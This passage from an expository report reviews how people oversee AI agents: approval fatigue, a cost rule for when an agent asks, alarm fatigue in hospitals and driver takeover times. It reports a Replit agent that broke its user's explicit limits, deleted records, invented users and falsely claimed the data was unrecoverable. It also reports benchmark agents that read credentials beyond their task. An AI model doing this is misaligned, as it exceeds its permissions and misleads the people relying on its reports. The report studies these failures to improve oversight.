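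The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentions it on the recording. The warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speeds were so low that the system treated its readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. The BEA does not claim to know how he interpreted this, but someone who trusted the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

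Clearer displays might not have saved the flight. The BEA also lists the crew's control inputs among the causes, and it criticises pilots' lack of training in flying manually at high altitude. But the crew's distrust of the warning was common, since nearly all the crews who had heard it in earlier incidents thought it was irrelevant.

An AI agent can easily report the consequences of a problem without its cause. If it loses its connection to the customer database and continues with last month's copy, it might report "3 retries failed, 212 records skipped, validation off". A manager would understand the situation much better from "I can't reach the live database, so this list is a month old".

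### Measuring what someone understands

Asking people to rate their own understanding of a system is the easiest way to check it, but the ratings can be wrong because people don't know what they have missed. Sarter and Woods note that participants often have to watch a replay of their own behaviour beside a replay of what was really happening before they accept that they were wrong. Other methods compare people's beliefs or actions with the facts.

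One way to check whether people still understand a system is to ask them to predict what it will do next. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a 2026 study, scored such predictions. Participants looked at charts and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one Class A or Class B. They had 20 practice rounds in which they saw the AI's answers, then 20 test rounds without them. Their score was the share of test rounds they predicted correctly. Someone who guesses will get about half of them right, so a score of 55% would show very little understanding.

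Outside the laboratory, people can often score much higher by guessing. If an agent finishes nine tasks in ten by sending a summary, a person who always predicts a summary will be right 90% of the time but wrong in the unusual cases, where prediction matters most. Prediction is therefore a better test of understanding in those cases. In the simulator, only five of the twenty pilots knew when to expect the indication that the mode for abandoning a landing was available.

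Another method is to freeze the task. In 1988 Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of complex situations, introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher halts a flight simulation at random moments, blanks the displays and asks the pilot about the situation. The researcher then compares the answers with the state of the simulation to see which facts the pilot had in mind. In an air traffic simulation, experienced controllers reported a smaller percentage of the aircraft when there were more aircraft.

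Sarter and Woods object to SAGAT mainly because stopping the task to ask about something changes what the person thinks about. A pilot who is asked about the autothrottle learns that it matters. His answer shows what he can recall when prompted, but not whether he would have thought of it himself. In the aborted take-off, some pilots could describe the modes only afterwards.

Software can often pause a real agent between two actions, which isn't possible with an aircraft in flight. The software could then hide the log and ask the manager what the agent has changed so far and whether she could undo it. The questions should cover only what she needs to know for her decisions, because she can understand the deletion without knowing which server holds the accounts.

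Researchers can also plant events in the task that a person who understands it would react to, as Sarter and Woods did in their simulator. This disturbs people less than asking them questions does, but it assumes that understanding shows in behaviour. The pilot who followed the procedure without understanding it would have passed, and a pilot who noticed a problem but decided to wait would have failed. Sarter and Woods therefore recommend asking people afterwards why they acted as they did.

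For the account agent, the software could add a customer who logged in yesterday to a list of accounts marked for deletion, then remove that customer before any deletion, whatever the manager decides. If she approves the list, she probably hasn't checked it. But catching a few planted errors wouldn't show that she checks well. A reviewer who misses 40% of errors, as controllers did in one set of recordings, still has about a 22% chance of catching three out of three (0.6³). If she learns that the lists contain fakes, she may look for those and stop thinking about the rule.

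The easiest measure compares the time someone spends reviewing with the amount of material to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits, the changes saved to a project, grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading all of that would take 25 to 50 hours a week. A developer who spends three hours on it leaves most of the code unread.

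A short review can be adequate, because experienced developers increasingly rely on approving plans and testing results. The manager can check a total and a one-line rule in ten seconds. She may also leave the window open during lunch, so a long review doesn't prove that she understood the work. The ratio is mainly useful for finding work that nobody can have read.

### Approving every step

Agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, and a log full of approvals looks like close supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished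 program.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Those who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't. One possible reason is that people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and grow tired of approval prompts. The survey relies on volunteers' reports of their own habits. It also doesn't measure understanding directly, and a developer who approves a request to read a file without close review may know exactly what it does.

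Even someone who reads every request can miss the overall result. Suppose the agent asks the manager to approve deletions in batches of 50. She expects it to delete about 400 accounts, so the ninth request should worry her, but she will notice only if she has been counting. If she hasn't, each batch looks like the last, and after 180 approvals all 9,000 accounts are gone. If every request also showed the planned total, she could object to the first one.

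Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that supervision of agents has a general weakness. People authorise a task and software checks individual operations, but the harm appears in the outcome, which nobody approved. Huang's main example is an entrepreneur who spent days building a prototype with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up 4,000 users.

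The case doesn't fit the argument perfectly, because the entrepreneur had written his limits in capital letters and the agent broke them. It better illustrates a person misunderstanding the system. When he asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him he couldn't, although he could. A person who relies on an agent's reports should have another way to check the facts that matter, such as a backup page that the agent doesn't write.

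More approval requests are unlikely to solve the problem. Of 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Milestones are also a natural time to show the result so far instead of the next command. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began overseeing their agents before the first request, while configuring them and planning the work.

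### Work its recipient cannot judge

An agent may work entirely in the open and still deliver something that the person can't evaluate. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) examined 18 public accounts by people who had built software with AI. One of them, who had never programmed before, rebuilt her project three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. Another kept careful archives of prompts across four tools but understood only a very small part of what the tools produced. Telling a system what you want is evidently a different skill from reading what it returns.

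Sato calls the problem an integration bottleneck, in which useful information reaches someone who can't act on it. In one case, a reviewer made two suggestions to a user. The user carried out the one that could be passed on as an instruction and abandoned the one that first required a judgement. Sato has only two confirmed cases, both based on people's own recollections, and describes the bottleneck as a candidate for further study. Still, the cases suggest giving recipients something they can check without expert knowledge. For example, the manager can check the statement "no customer with an open account is on this list" even though she can't judge a database script.

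People with more expertise have a version of the same problem. Of the 21 respondents to *Hedwig*'s survey, 20 had programmed for at least eight years. Twelve of the 21 worried about losing their understanding of their code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) identifies three demands that recur throughout the supervision of coding agents, one of which is keeping up with work that the supervisor didn't write.

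*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. A company that measures only how quickly people finish tasks would not detect this loss of understanding.

The case study concerns a woman without formal training in software engineering who used an agent as the main developer of a healthcare platform now in use. She could not have built the platform alone, so asking her to review the code line by line would have been pointless. The researchers interviewed her twice and examined the project's records to find out how she controlled the work instead.

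### Whether explanations help

One remedy is for the system to explain itself. Researchers test explanations by their simulatability, or how well a person can predict the system's outputs after reading them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies this test to language models' explanations of their own answers, with both human users and language models making the predictions.

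*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding that explanations improve predictions more when a task depends on skill than when it depends on knowledge. A plausible reason is that an explanation of a skill gives the reader a method to apply to the next case, whereas the next factual question may depend on a fact the explanation never mentioned. The paper's subtitle also warns that language models used in place of people in studies "can bypass explanations". If a model can work out the answer without the explanation, its success doesn't show that the explanation would help a person.

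Explanations can also do harm. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting results. In one, explanations helped people judge whether a program's share price predictions were correct, but in another they made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Other research found a trade-off between how highly people rated a system and how well they performed with it, so user satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation.

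Some users read a model's written reasoning for clues about what it will do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so written reasoning is becoming a weaker sign of what a model is doing.

An explanation is useful to the manager only if it lets her predict what will happen to a particular account. She can do that with "I will delete every account closed more than 18 months ago," but not with "I selected accounts that meet the inactivity criteria," which sounds reasonable but doesn't state the criteria.

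### Asking the manager what will happen

Before a deletion that can't be undone, the agent can test whether the manager has understood its plan by showing it to her, hiding it, and asking, "How many accounts will I delete?" Her answer shows what she thinks the agent is about to do, whereas asking how many accounts she expects before showing her the plan, as an aid to read-back, brings out what she wants.

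If she answers "about 400" and the plan lists 9,000, she has misread it or never read it, and the agent should leave the accounts alone until it has sorted out the difference with her. If she answers "9,000", she has at least seen the number, and since she wanted 400 she has probably noticed the problem. The same method would have caught her mistake about the accounts that were "ready for removal". If the agent had asked how many of them it had deleted so far, she would have said all of them, when it had deleted none.

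People can easily remember a number for ten seconds without thinking about it, and "about 400" would be close enough to pass as a correct answer for the list of 430 accounts. So the agent should also ask about a specific case, such as "Will I delete an account that its customer closed 20 months ago?" She will say no, because she has the two-year policy in mind, but the agent would delete the account under its 18-month rule.

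The agent can ask this question without knowing that its rule is wrong, by choosing accounts close to the cut-off or accounts that another plausible reading of "inactive" would treat differently. If her answer differs from the agent's, either of them could be mistaken, so the agent should show her the account, its own answer and the rule behind it, and let her correct the rule.

The check takes the manager's time, and if the agent quizzed her before every harmless step, she would soon answer without thinking, much as developers approve commands. It also misses anything nobody thinks to ask about. If both questions are about which accounts the agent will delete, she can answer them perfectly and still not know that it will erase the invoices stored with them.

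## Deciding when to stop and ask

Every question takes the manager's time, and an agent that asked about everything would leave her doing most of the work herself. The agent therefore has to choose which actions to ask about, and can do so by comparing the damage a question would probably prevent with the time she would lose to the interruption.

### What a question is worth

Let p be the chance that the agent has misread the instruction, and q the chance that asking would correct the misreading. L is the loss if the agent acts on the misreading, and c is the loss from interrupting the manager, including any delay.

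If the agent goes ahead without asking, it can expect to lose p·L on average. If it asks, it pays c for certain, and a misreading survives the question with probability 1 − q. Asking is therefore cheaper when

c + p(1 − q)L < pL

which simplifies to

p·q·L > c

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has misread "inactive", that asking a question would always correct the misreading (q = 1), and that an interruption costs €5. The agent could delete the accounts permanently or suspend them, which would lock customers out but keep their data.

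| Action | Loss if misread (L) | Loss a question prevents on average (p·q·L) | Decision | Ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion | €20,000 | €200 | Ask | 1 in 4,000 |
| Reversible suspension | €200 | €2 | Go ahead | 1 in 40 |

The last column comes from rearranging the rule to p > c/(qL). The agent is equally unsure in both rows, but its threshold for asking is a hundred times higher when the action is reversible. Conformal prediction's threshold does not depend on the size of the loss.

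To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 4,000, an agent would need to interpret about 12,000 similar instructions without a mistake, compared with about 120 for the suspension. Even after 4,000 without a mistake, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 4,000. The agent should therefore ask before any permanent deletion of this size, however sure it is. Asking also protects the manager when the agent is confident in the wrong reading.

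The agent has to apply the rule to the whole job, because every deletion depends on the same reading of "inactive" and one misreading would cause all 8,600 wrong deletions. If those deletions cost €20,000, each one costs about €2.33. An agent that considered the accounts one at a time would expect to lose about two cents on each, and would delete all 9,000 without asking.

The €200 figure for the suspension also holds only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A customer who can't log in will probably complain within days. But if the company's software erases suspended accounts after 30 days, a suspension that nobody checks becomes a deletion, so the agent should ask before then.

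The rule can lead to bad decisions if the manager approves requests without reading them. With q at 0.02, asking about the permanent deletion prevents only €4 of expected loss, less than the €5 cost of asking, so the agent would go ahead despite an expected loss of €200. The rule considers only asking and going ahead, and leaves out other options such as suspending the accounts first.

### How many alarms are real

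An agent could use a detector, such as one that samples several readings of an instruction, to decide which actions to ask about. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions and misreads the instruction in 100 of them. The detector catches 80% of the misreadings and wrongly flags 5% of the other actions.

| | Misread | Read correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

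Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, point to real misreadings, because the agent reads far more instructions correctly than incorrectly. Catching every misreading would raise this share only to 17%. Reducing the share of correctly read instructions that the detector flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to 45%.

A detector whose flags are wrong six times out of seven may still be worth using. A flag raises the chance of a misreading from 1% to 14%, so asking about a flagged suspension costs €5 and prevents about €28 of expected loss. Without a flag, the chance falls to 0.2%, and asking would prevent only 42 cents of expected loss. The permanent deletion carries an expected loss of about €42 even without a flag, so the agent should ask either way. With these figures, the detector changes the decision only when the possible loss is between about €36 and €2,400.

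These sums assume that the manager reads the 575th alarm as carefully as the first. Hospitals have good reason to doubt that.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people receive so many alarms, most of them false or unimportant, that they respond slowly or not at all. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Specialist nurses examined 12,671 alarms that signalled dangerous heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

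The same paper describes a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms. None of the staff on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), from the body that accredits American hospitals, counted 80 deaths and 13 serious injuries related to alarms over about four years. ECRI (2013), a patient safety organisation, notes that hospitals under-report such events. But the category is broad, and the totals don't show how many of these deaths were due to alarm fatigue.

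Direct evidence of alarm fatigue came later. In *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) wrote that few data supported its existence in hospitals. By 2016, two studies had linked heavy exposure to alarms with slower responses from nurses. Bonafide later filmed nurses in a children's hospital. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site, summarizes that work in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) and gives an average response time of over ten minutes. Fewer than 1% of the alarms required action, so slow responses were usually harmless, and people learn to respond slowly when it does no harm.

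Doctors' computers also interrupt them with drug warnings and care reminders, and research on these alerts gives a better idea of why people stop responding. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations on records from 112 primary care clinicians. The first was overload, in which people receive more alerts than they can sort through, and the second was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert as they get used to it.

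The data fitted overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But when the clinic introduced six new reminders, acceptance did not decline over time. These figures compare different clinicians, so they don't prove that extra reminders caused the drop, and ignoring a reminder is often the right decision. Still, they suggest that sending fewer reminders would help more than redesigning them, and that the agent should store the manager's answers so that it never asks the same thing twice.

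Alarm fatigue lowers q in the cost rule. If the manager reads only one alarm in ten properly, a question about a flagged suspension prevents €2.80 of expected loss instead of €28, which is less than the €5 of her time it takes. She would have to read about 18% of alarms properly for the question to break even. Each question also makes her a little less likely to read the next one, so its full cost is more than €5.

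Hospitals have tried grading their alerts so that staff don't overlook the important ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital where software checks prescriptions at three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. This is partly because the hospital kept mandatory alerts for the most serious errors. Even so, it sent more than 52,000 reminders to stop 517 prescriptions. The account agent could similarly stop to ask only before actions it can't undo, and put minor doubts in a daily report.

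### When in the task to ask

Timing also affects whether a question is useful. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. For an agent, asking too late is a greater danger than asking too early.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly the answer to a question loses its value. They took 84 tasks with some information missing, such as the goal or the source of the data, and ran them on up to four models. At a chosen point in each run, a message supplied the missing information, with wording such as "By the way, I should have mentioned". The agents could not ask for the information, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice that they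 needed it.

Each score below is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. The first two columns of scores come from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks using software tools, and the last comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code-repair tasks.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal, tool tasks | Missing data source, tool tasks | Missing goal, code repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
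| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the tool tasks, which took only 6 to 20 actions, clarifying the goal 10% of the way through, at the first or second action, was almost as good as stating it at the start. By 70% of the way through, clarifying it was no better than not clarifying it at all. A missing data source mattered less, probably because agents can find some of that information by exploring.

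In the code repairs, by contrast, even very late clarification of the goal helped. This contradicts the claim in the paper's own abstract that clarification of any kind after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none at all. Some of the repairs were so short that every message arrived at the first action, so they can't show whether timing mattered. In a third set of tasks, simulated office work, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and the timing of goal clarification made no clear difference. The drop from 0.78 to 0.39 comes from 18 combinations of task and model in one benchmark, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

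Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much of the work already depends on the missing information:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t))

VOI(t) is the value of the information at time t, and C(t) is the share of actions so far that depend on it. The formula assumes that nobody can undo those actions. If the account agent has already deleted three-quarters of the 9,000 accounts, an answer can save at most about a quarter of the €20,000, so L in the cost rule should include only the loss that a question can still prevent. The agent should ask what "inactive" means before the first deletion, but it can safely leave a question about the format of its report until later.

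In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each for 100 sessions on seven office tasks with missing information. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. In the tool tasks, that would be late to ask about a missing goal.

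Asking more often didn't lead to more success. Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number, but in their examples GPT-5.2's questions were more specific. The models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how asking questions affects success. All three models are also older than the strongest models of late 2026.

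### Agents ask when they are stuck

An agent is more likely to ask about a missing goal than about a missing rule, because it can't easily finish the task without a goal. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, each in seven versions. One version was complete, and in each of the other six a goal, context or constraint (a rule such as which files the agent may open) was either vague or missing. The models ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context, for a total of 20,160 runs.

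The researchers scored task completion separately from compliance with the rules in the complete instructions. When agents received the complete instructions, they finished 77.0% of tasks and followed the rules in 98.7% of runs.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
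| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 15.6% |
| Vague constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Unclear constraints, averaged over the vague and missing versions, reduced completion by 2.1 points and compliance by 73.0. When the constraint was missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions but almost always broke the rule, and no run both finished the task and complied.

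Agents can hardly follow rules that nobody has given them, so the 4.7% is partly a result of the design. But an agent might have thought to ask about some of the rules. In one task, an agent created the required storage bucket in all three runs with complete instructions and in all three with the constraint missing. In the runs with the constraint missing, it also read the account's profile and master credentials, which a person checking only the bucket would not have noticed.

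The manager's two-year definition of "inactive" would cause the same trouble. The agent can delete accounts without knowing the definition, so nothing in the task prompts it to ask. A developer who wants the agent to ask about rules has to require it, for example by blocking the delete command until someone supplies a retention period.

The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. One DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and in 3.0% in OpenClaw. A company whose agent asks too rarely may therefore be able to correct this by changing the harness instead of the model.

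Answering the agents' questions would have helped little when a constraint was missing. Nobody answered them in the experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect by assuming that agents who asked would then do as well as with complete instructions. Under that assumption, the share of runs that both finished and complied would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when a goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing, because agents so rarely asked about constraints.

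### How often a coding agent stops in use

Researchers create the gaps in benchmarks on purpose, so everyday work is a useful comparison. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

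Another model-written analysis grouped the reasons for these stops. The most common reasons for each side were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To fill in technical details or put Claude right | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
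| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were mainly to clarify an unclear request, although some of the stops to offer a choice between approaches probably also clarified what the user wanted. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply context or corrections, and at least some of those interruptions must have come after a point where Claude should have asked.

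The data don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. In Plan Mode, Claude presents a plan for approval before it starts. Claude itself classified the sessions, almost all of which concerned software. Claude may have asked more questions on harder tasks because it recognised its own doubt, but harder tasks also contain more decisions to ask about.

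### Training an agent to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask at better moments. Anthropic places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. The document that sets out Claude's intended values likewise favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed". Anthropic cites the usage data as a sign that this training has an effect, but there is no comparison model that lacked the training, so it isn't possible to tell from the data how much the training contributed. Rewarding pauses could also teach a model to ask when it doesn't need to.

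*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on the difference a question makes to its choice. For example, suppose the agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking whether the user has a deadline could.

Their method runs the same conversation in two ways, several times each. In one, the agent first asks a particular question. In the other, it carries on as it normally would, and may still ask something later. The value of the question is the difference in average score:

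g = Q − V

Q is the average score when the agent asks the question first, and V is the average when it carries on. A second, smaller model learns to predict g from the conversation so far, and the agent asks only if the highest predicted g is above zero. The method is close to the cost rule, but it measures the net benefit directly instead of estimating p, q and L separately. A question whose answer the agent would ignore has a g of zero, or less if asking is penalized.

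The value of a question changes as the agent improves, because the agent may get better at using answers or at managing without them. The method therefore keeps measuring new pairs during training. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it had the highest average score in all ten tests. It beat the best alternative by 13.2 points on a travel task and by 6.5 points at judging whether a request was incomplete.

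The training requires a simulated user whose goal the researchers know, so that they can replay the same conversation. The agent therefore learns the value of a question from a benchmark's scoring, including any penalty for interrupting the user. If the benchmark doesn't penalize questions, the agent won't learn to spare the manager's time. If it penalizes deleting the wrong accounts no more than misnaming a file, the agent won't learn to be more careful about deletion. A company could use this method to improve the agent's questions, but it should still set the rule for permanent deletions itself.

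### Do questions defeat the purpose of delegating?

One objection to stopping to ask is that people hand work to an agent so that they don't have to think about it. Anthropic accepts that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. For example, a manager who has to answer twenty questions about a database query could have written it herself in that time.

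The cost rule partly addresses this by excluding any question that costs more than it is likely to save. Irreversible actions also seem to be rare. Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones. Asking about all of them would cost €400 and interrupt people far less than the detector's 575 alarms. If the agent misread the instructions for 1% of these actions and each mistake cost €20,000, asking would prevent about €16,000 of expected loss.

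The 0.8% is a rough guide. Claude judged each action separately, without seeing the whole task, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample. If an agent's job is to delete accounts, a larger share of its actions will be irreversible. But Anthropic's category also includes emails to customers, many of which could do little damage.

The agent can also ask fewer questions by looking for answers first. If the company's retention policy defines an inactive account, the agent should read the policy and then ask the manager only whether she means that definition. It can combine the remaining questions into one message before it starts. Similarly, a doctor interviewed in the hospital study wanted a single alert when all the blood tests were back.

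Experienced users seem to want fewer requests for approval while keeping some control. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting can replace questions when a mistake takes time to develop or is easy to undo, as mistakes in code often are. They can't replace the question about the accounts, because a database can delete thousands of records before the manager has read the first line of the log.

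The objection is strongest when an interruption is expensive. If the manager is on a long flight and a day's delay would cost €500, then under the rule the agent should go ahead with the permanent deletion, because asking would prevent only €200 of expected loss. But the agent could suspend the accounts now and ask about the deletion when she lands. Work would continue, and a mistake would cost about €200 instead of €20,000.

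The company can also check whether the questions are worth asking by recording how often an answer changes what the agent does. If the manager has approved 200 suspensions in a row without correcting one, the agent's error rate on suspensions is probably below 1.5%. That is under the threshold of 1 in 40, so the agent can stop asking about them, provided the manager was reading the questions. She could have stopped reading after the first dozen and produced the same record, so before the agent stops asking, the company should slip in a few suspensions that she ought to reject.

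## Alerting a person and handing over control

When an agent stops to ask a question, it still has to reach the manager, who may be busy, and she has to catch up on a job she had stopped thinking about. Researchers have measured this kind of handover most closely in cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself on certain roads and the driver may watch a video, but he has to take the wheel when the car signals that it can't continue.

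### How long a driver needs

A takeover request signals the driver to take back control from the automation. The time budget runs from the request to the point where the automation can no longer cope, such as the end of the lane markings. The takeover time, which is how long the driver needs to regain control, must fit within that budget.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. Researchers agree that takeover time ends when manual driving starts, but they disagree about when that is. Some say it starts when the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues use the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its range.

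Drivers put their hands on the wheel almost by reflex, and the time this takes varies little between situations. Steering or braking on purpose requires some idea of what is happening on the road, so the time to do that varies much more. Even the time to steer or brake is only a proxy for awareness, because a driver who jerks the wheel in fright also turns it by more than 2 degrees.

Across 520 cases in the literature, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four car manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers with a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds. Because of this gap, Liang and colleagues warn that times from driving simulators, where researchers do much of this work, can differ a lot from times in real cars. Most drivers' times cluster at the shorter end, but a minority take far longer, so allowing only the average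 time would leave that minority without enough time to steer clear.

### What the warning changes

Carmakers can choose how to deliver the request. Yoon and colleagues (2019) tried every combination of a visual signal, a sound and a vibration on drivers who were either talking on the phone or watching a video. These are the average takeover times in seconds:

| Signal | On the phone | Watching a video |
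|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Sound and vibration | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Drivers responded about 0.3 seconds faster to two signals together than to one, and adding a third made no further difference. At 120 km/h, a car travels ten metres in 0.3 seconds. Drivers responded slowest to a visual signal alone, probably because they have to be looking in the right direction to see it. But it is the only one of the three that can easily show them what to do, for example with a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The differences between signals are small compared with those between drivers, whose response times had a standard deviation of around a second.

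Distraction matters less than one might expect. In the table, drivers on the phone were slower than drivers watching a video, whatever the signal. But when Körber and colleagues (2016) compared drivers on the phone with drivers doing nothing else, those on the phone were between 0.16 seconds faster and 0.38 seconds slower on average. Heavy traffic added 0.9 to 1 second compared with light traffic. At least in that experiment, what drivers had to understand when they looked up slowed them more than what they had been doing before. The same may well apply to a manager who opens a message from an agent in the middle of a complicated job.

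### Fast reactions and good ones

Drivers who have less time to take over from an automated car react sooner but often drive worse. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given five seconds took over in 2.10 seconds on average, while those given seven seconds took 2.89. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time tend to over-react, while those with more time drive more steadily and have fewer accidents. A short takeover time can therefore mean that the request to take over came too late.

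Researchers also disagree about what a good takeover is. Some count it as good if the car never came close to hitting anything, measured by the shortest time to collision. Others point out that a driver can achieve this by braking hard, which is unpleasant and may surprise the car behind. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use and warn that, without a common standard, studies can reach opposite conclusions.

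The most common budget in experiments is seven seconds, although Gold and colleagues found that drivers had little awareness of the situation when they had only that long. Recommendations in the literature range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed figure with a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is extra time for the driver to settle and to allow for errors in the prediction. Working back from ten studies gives an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. In eight of those studies, however, the recommended time budget was the longest or the only one tested. The six-second average therefore partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test, and drivers might do better with more time.

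A driver who is asked to take over long before he can see a reason to may think the request is a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as drivers get more warning time, reach a peak and then slowly decline, but they leave it to others to measure this.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have had to set specific numbers. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and brakes for itself at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the car has to give control back to the driver, it follows this sequence.

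| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Shows a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, switches off any video on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds a vibration, unless it is standing still |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts braking to a standstill with its hazard lights on, if the driver hasn't taken over |

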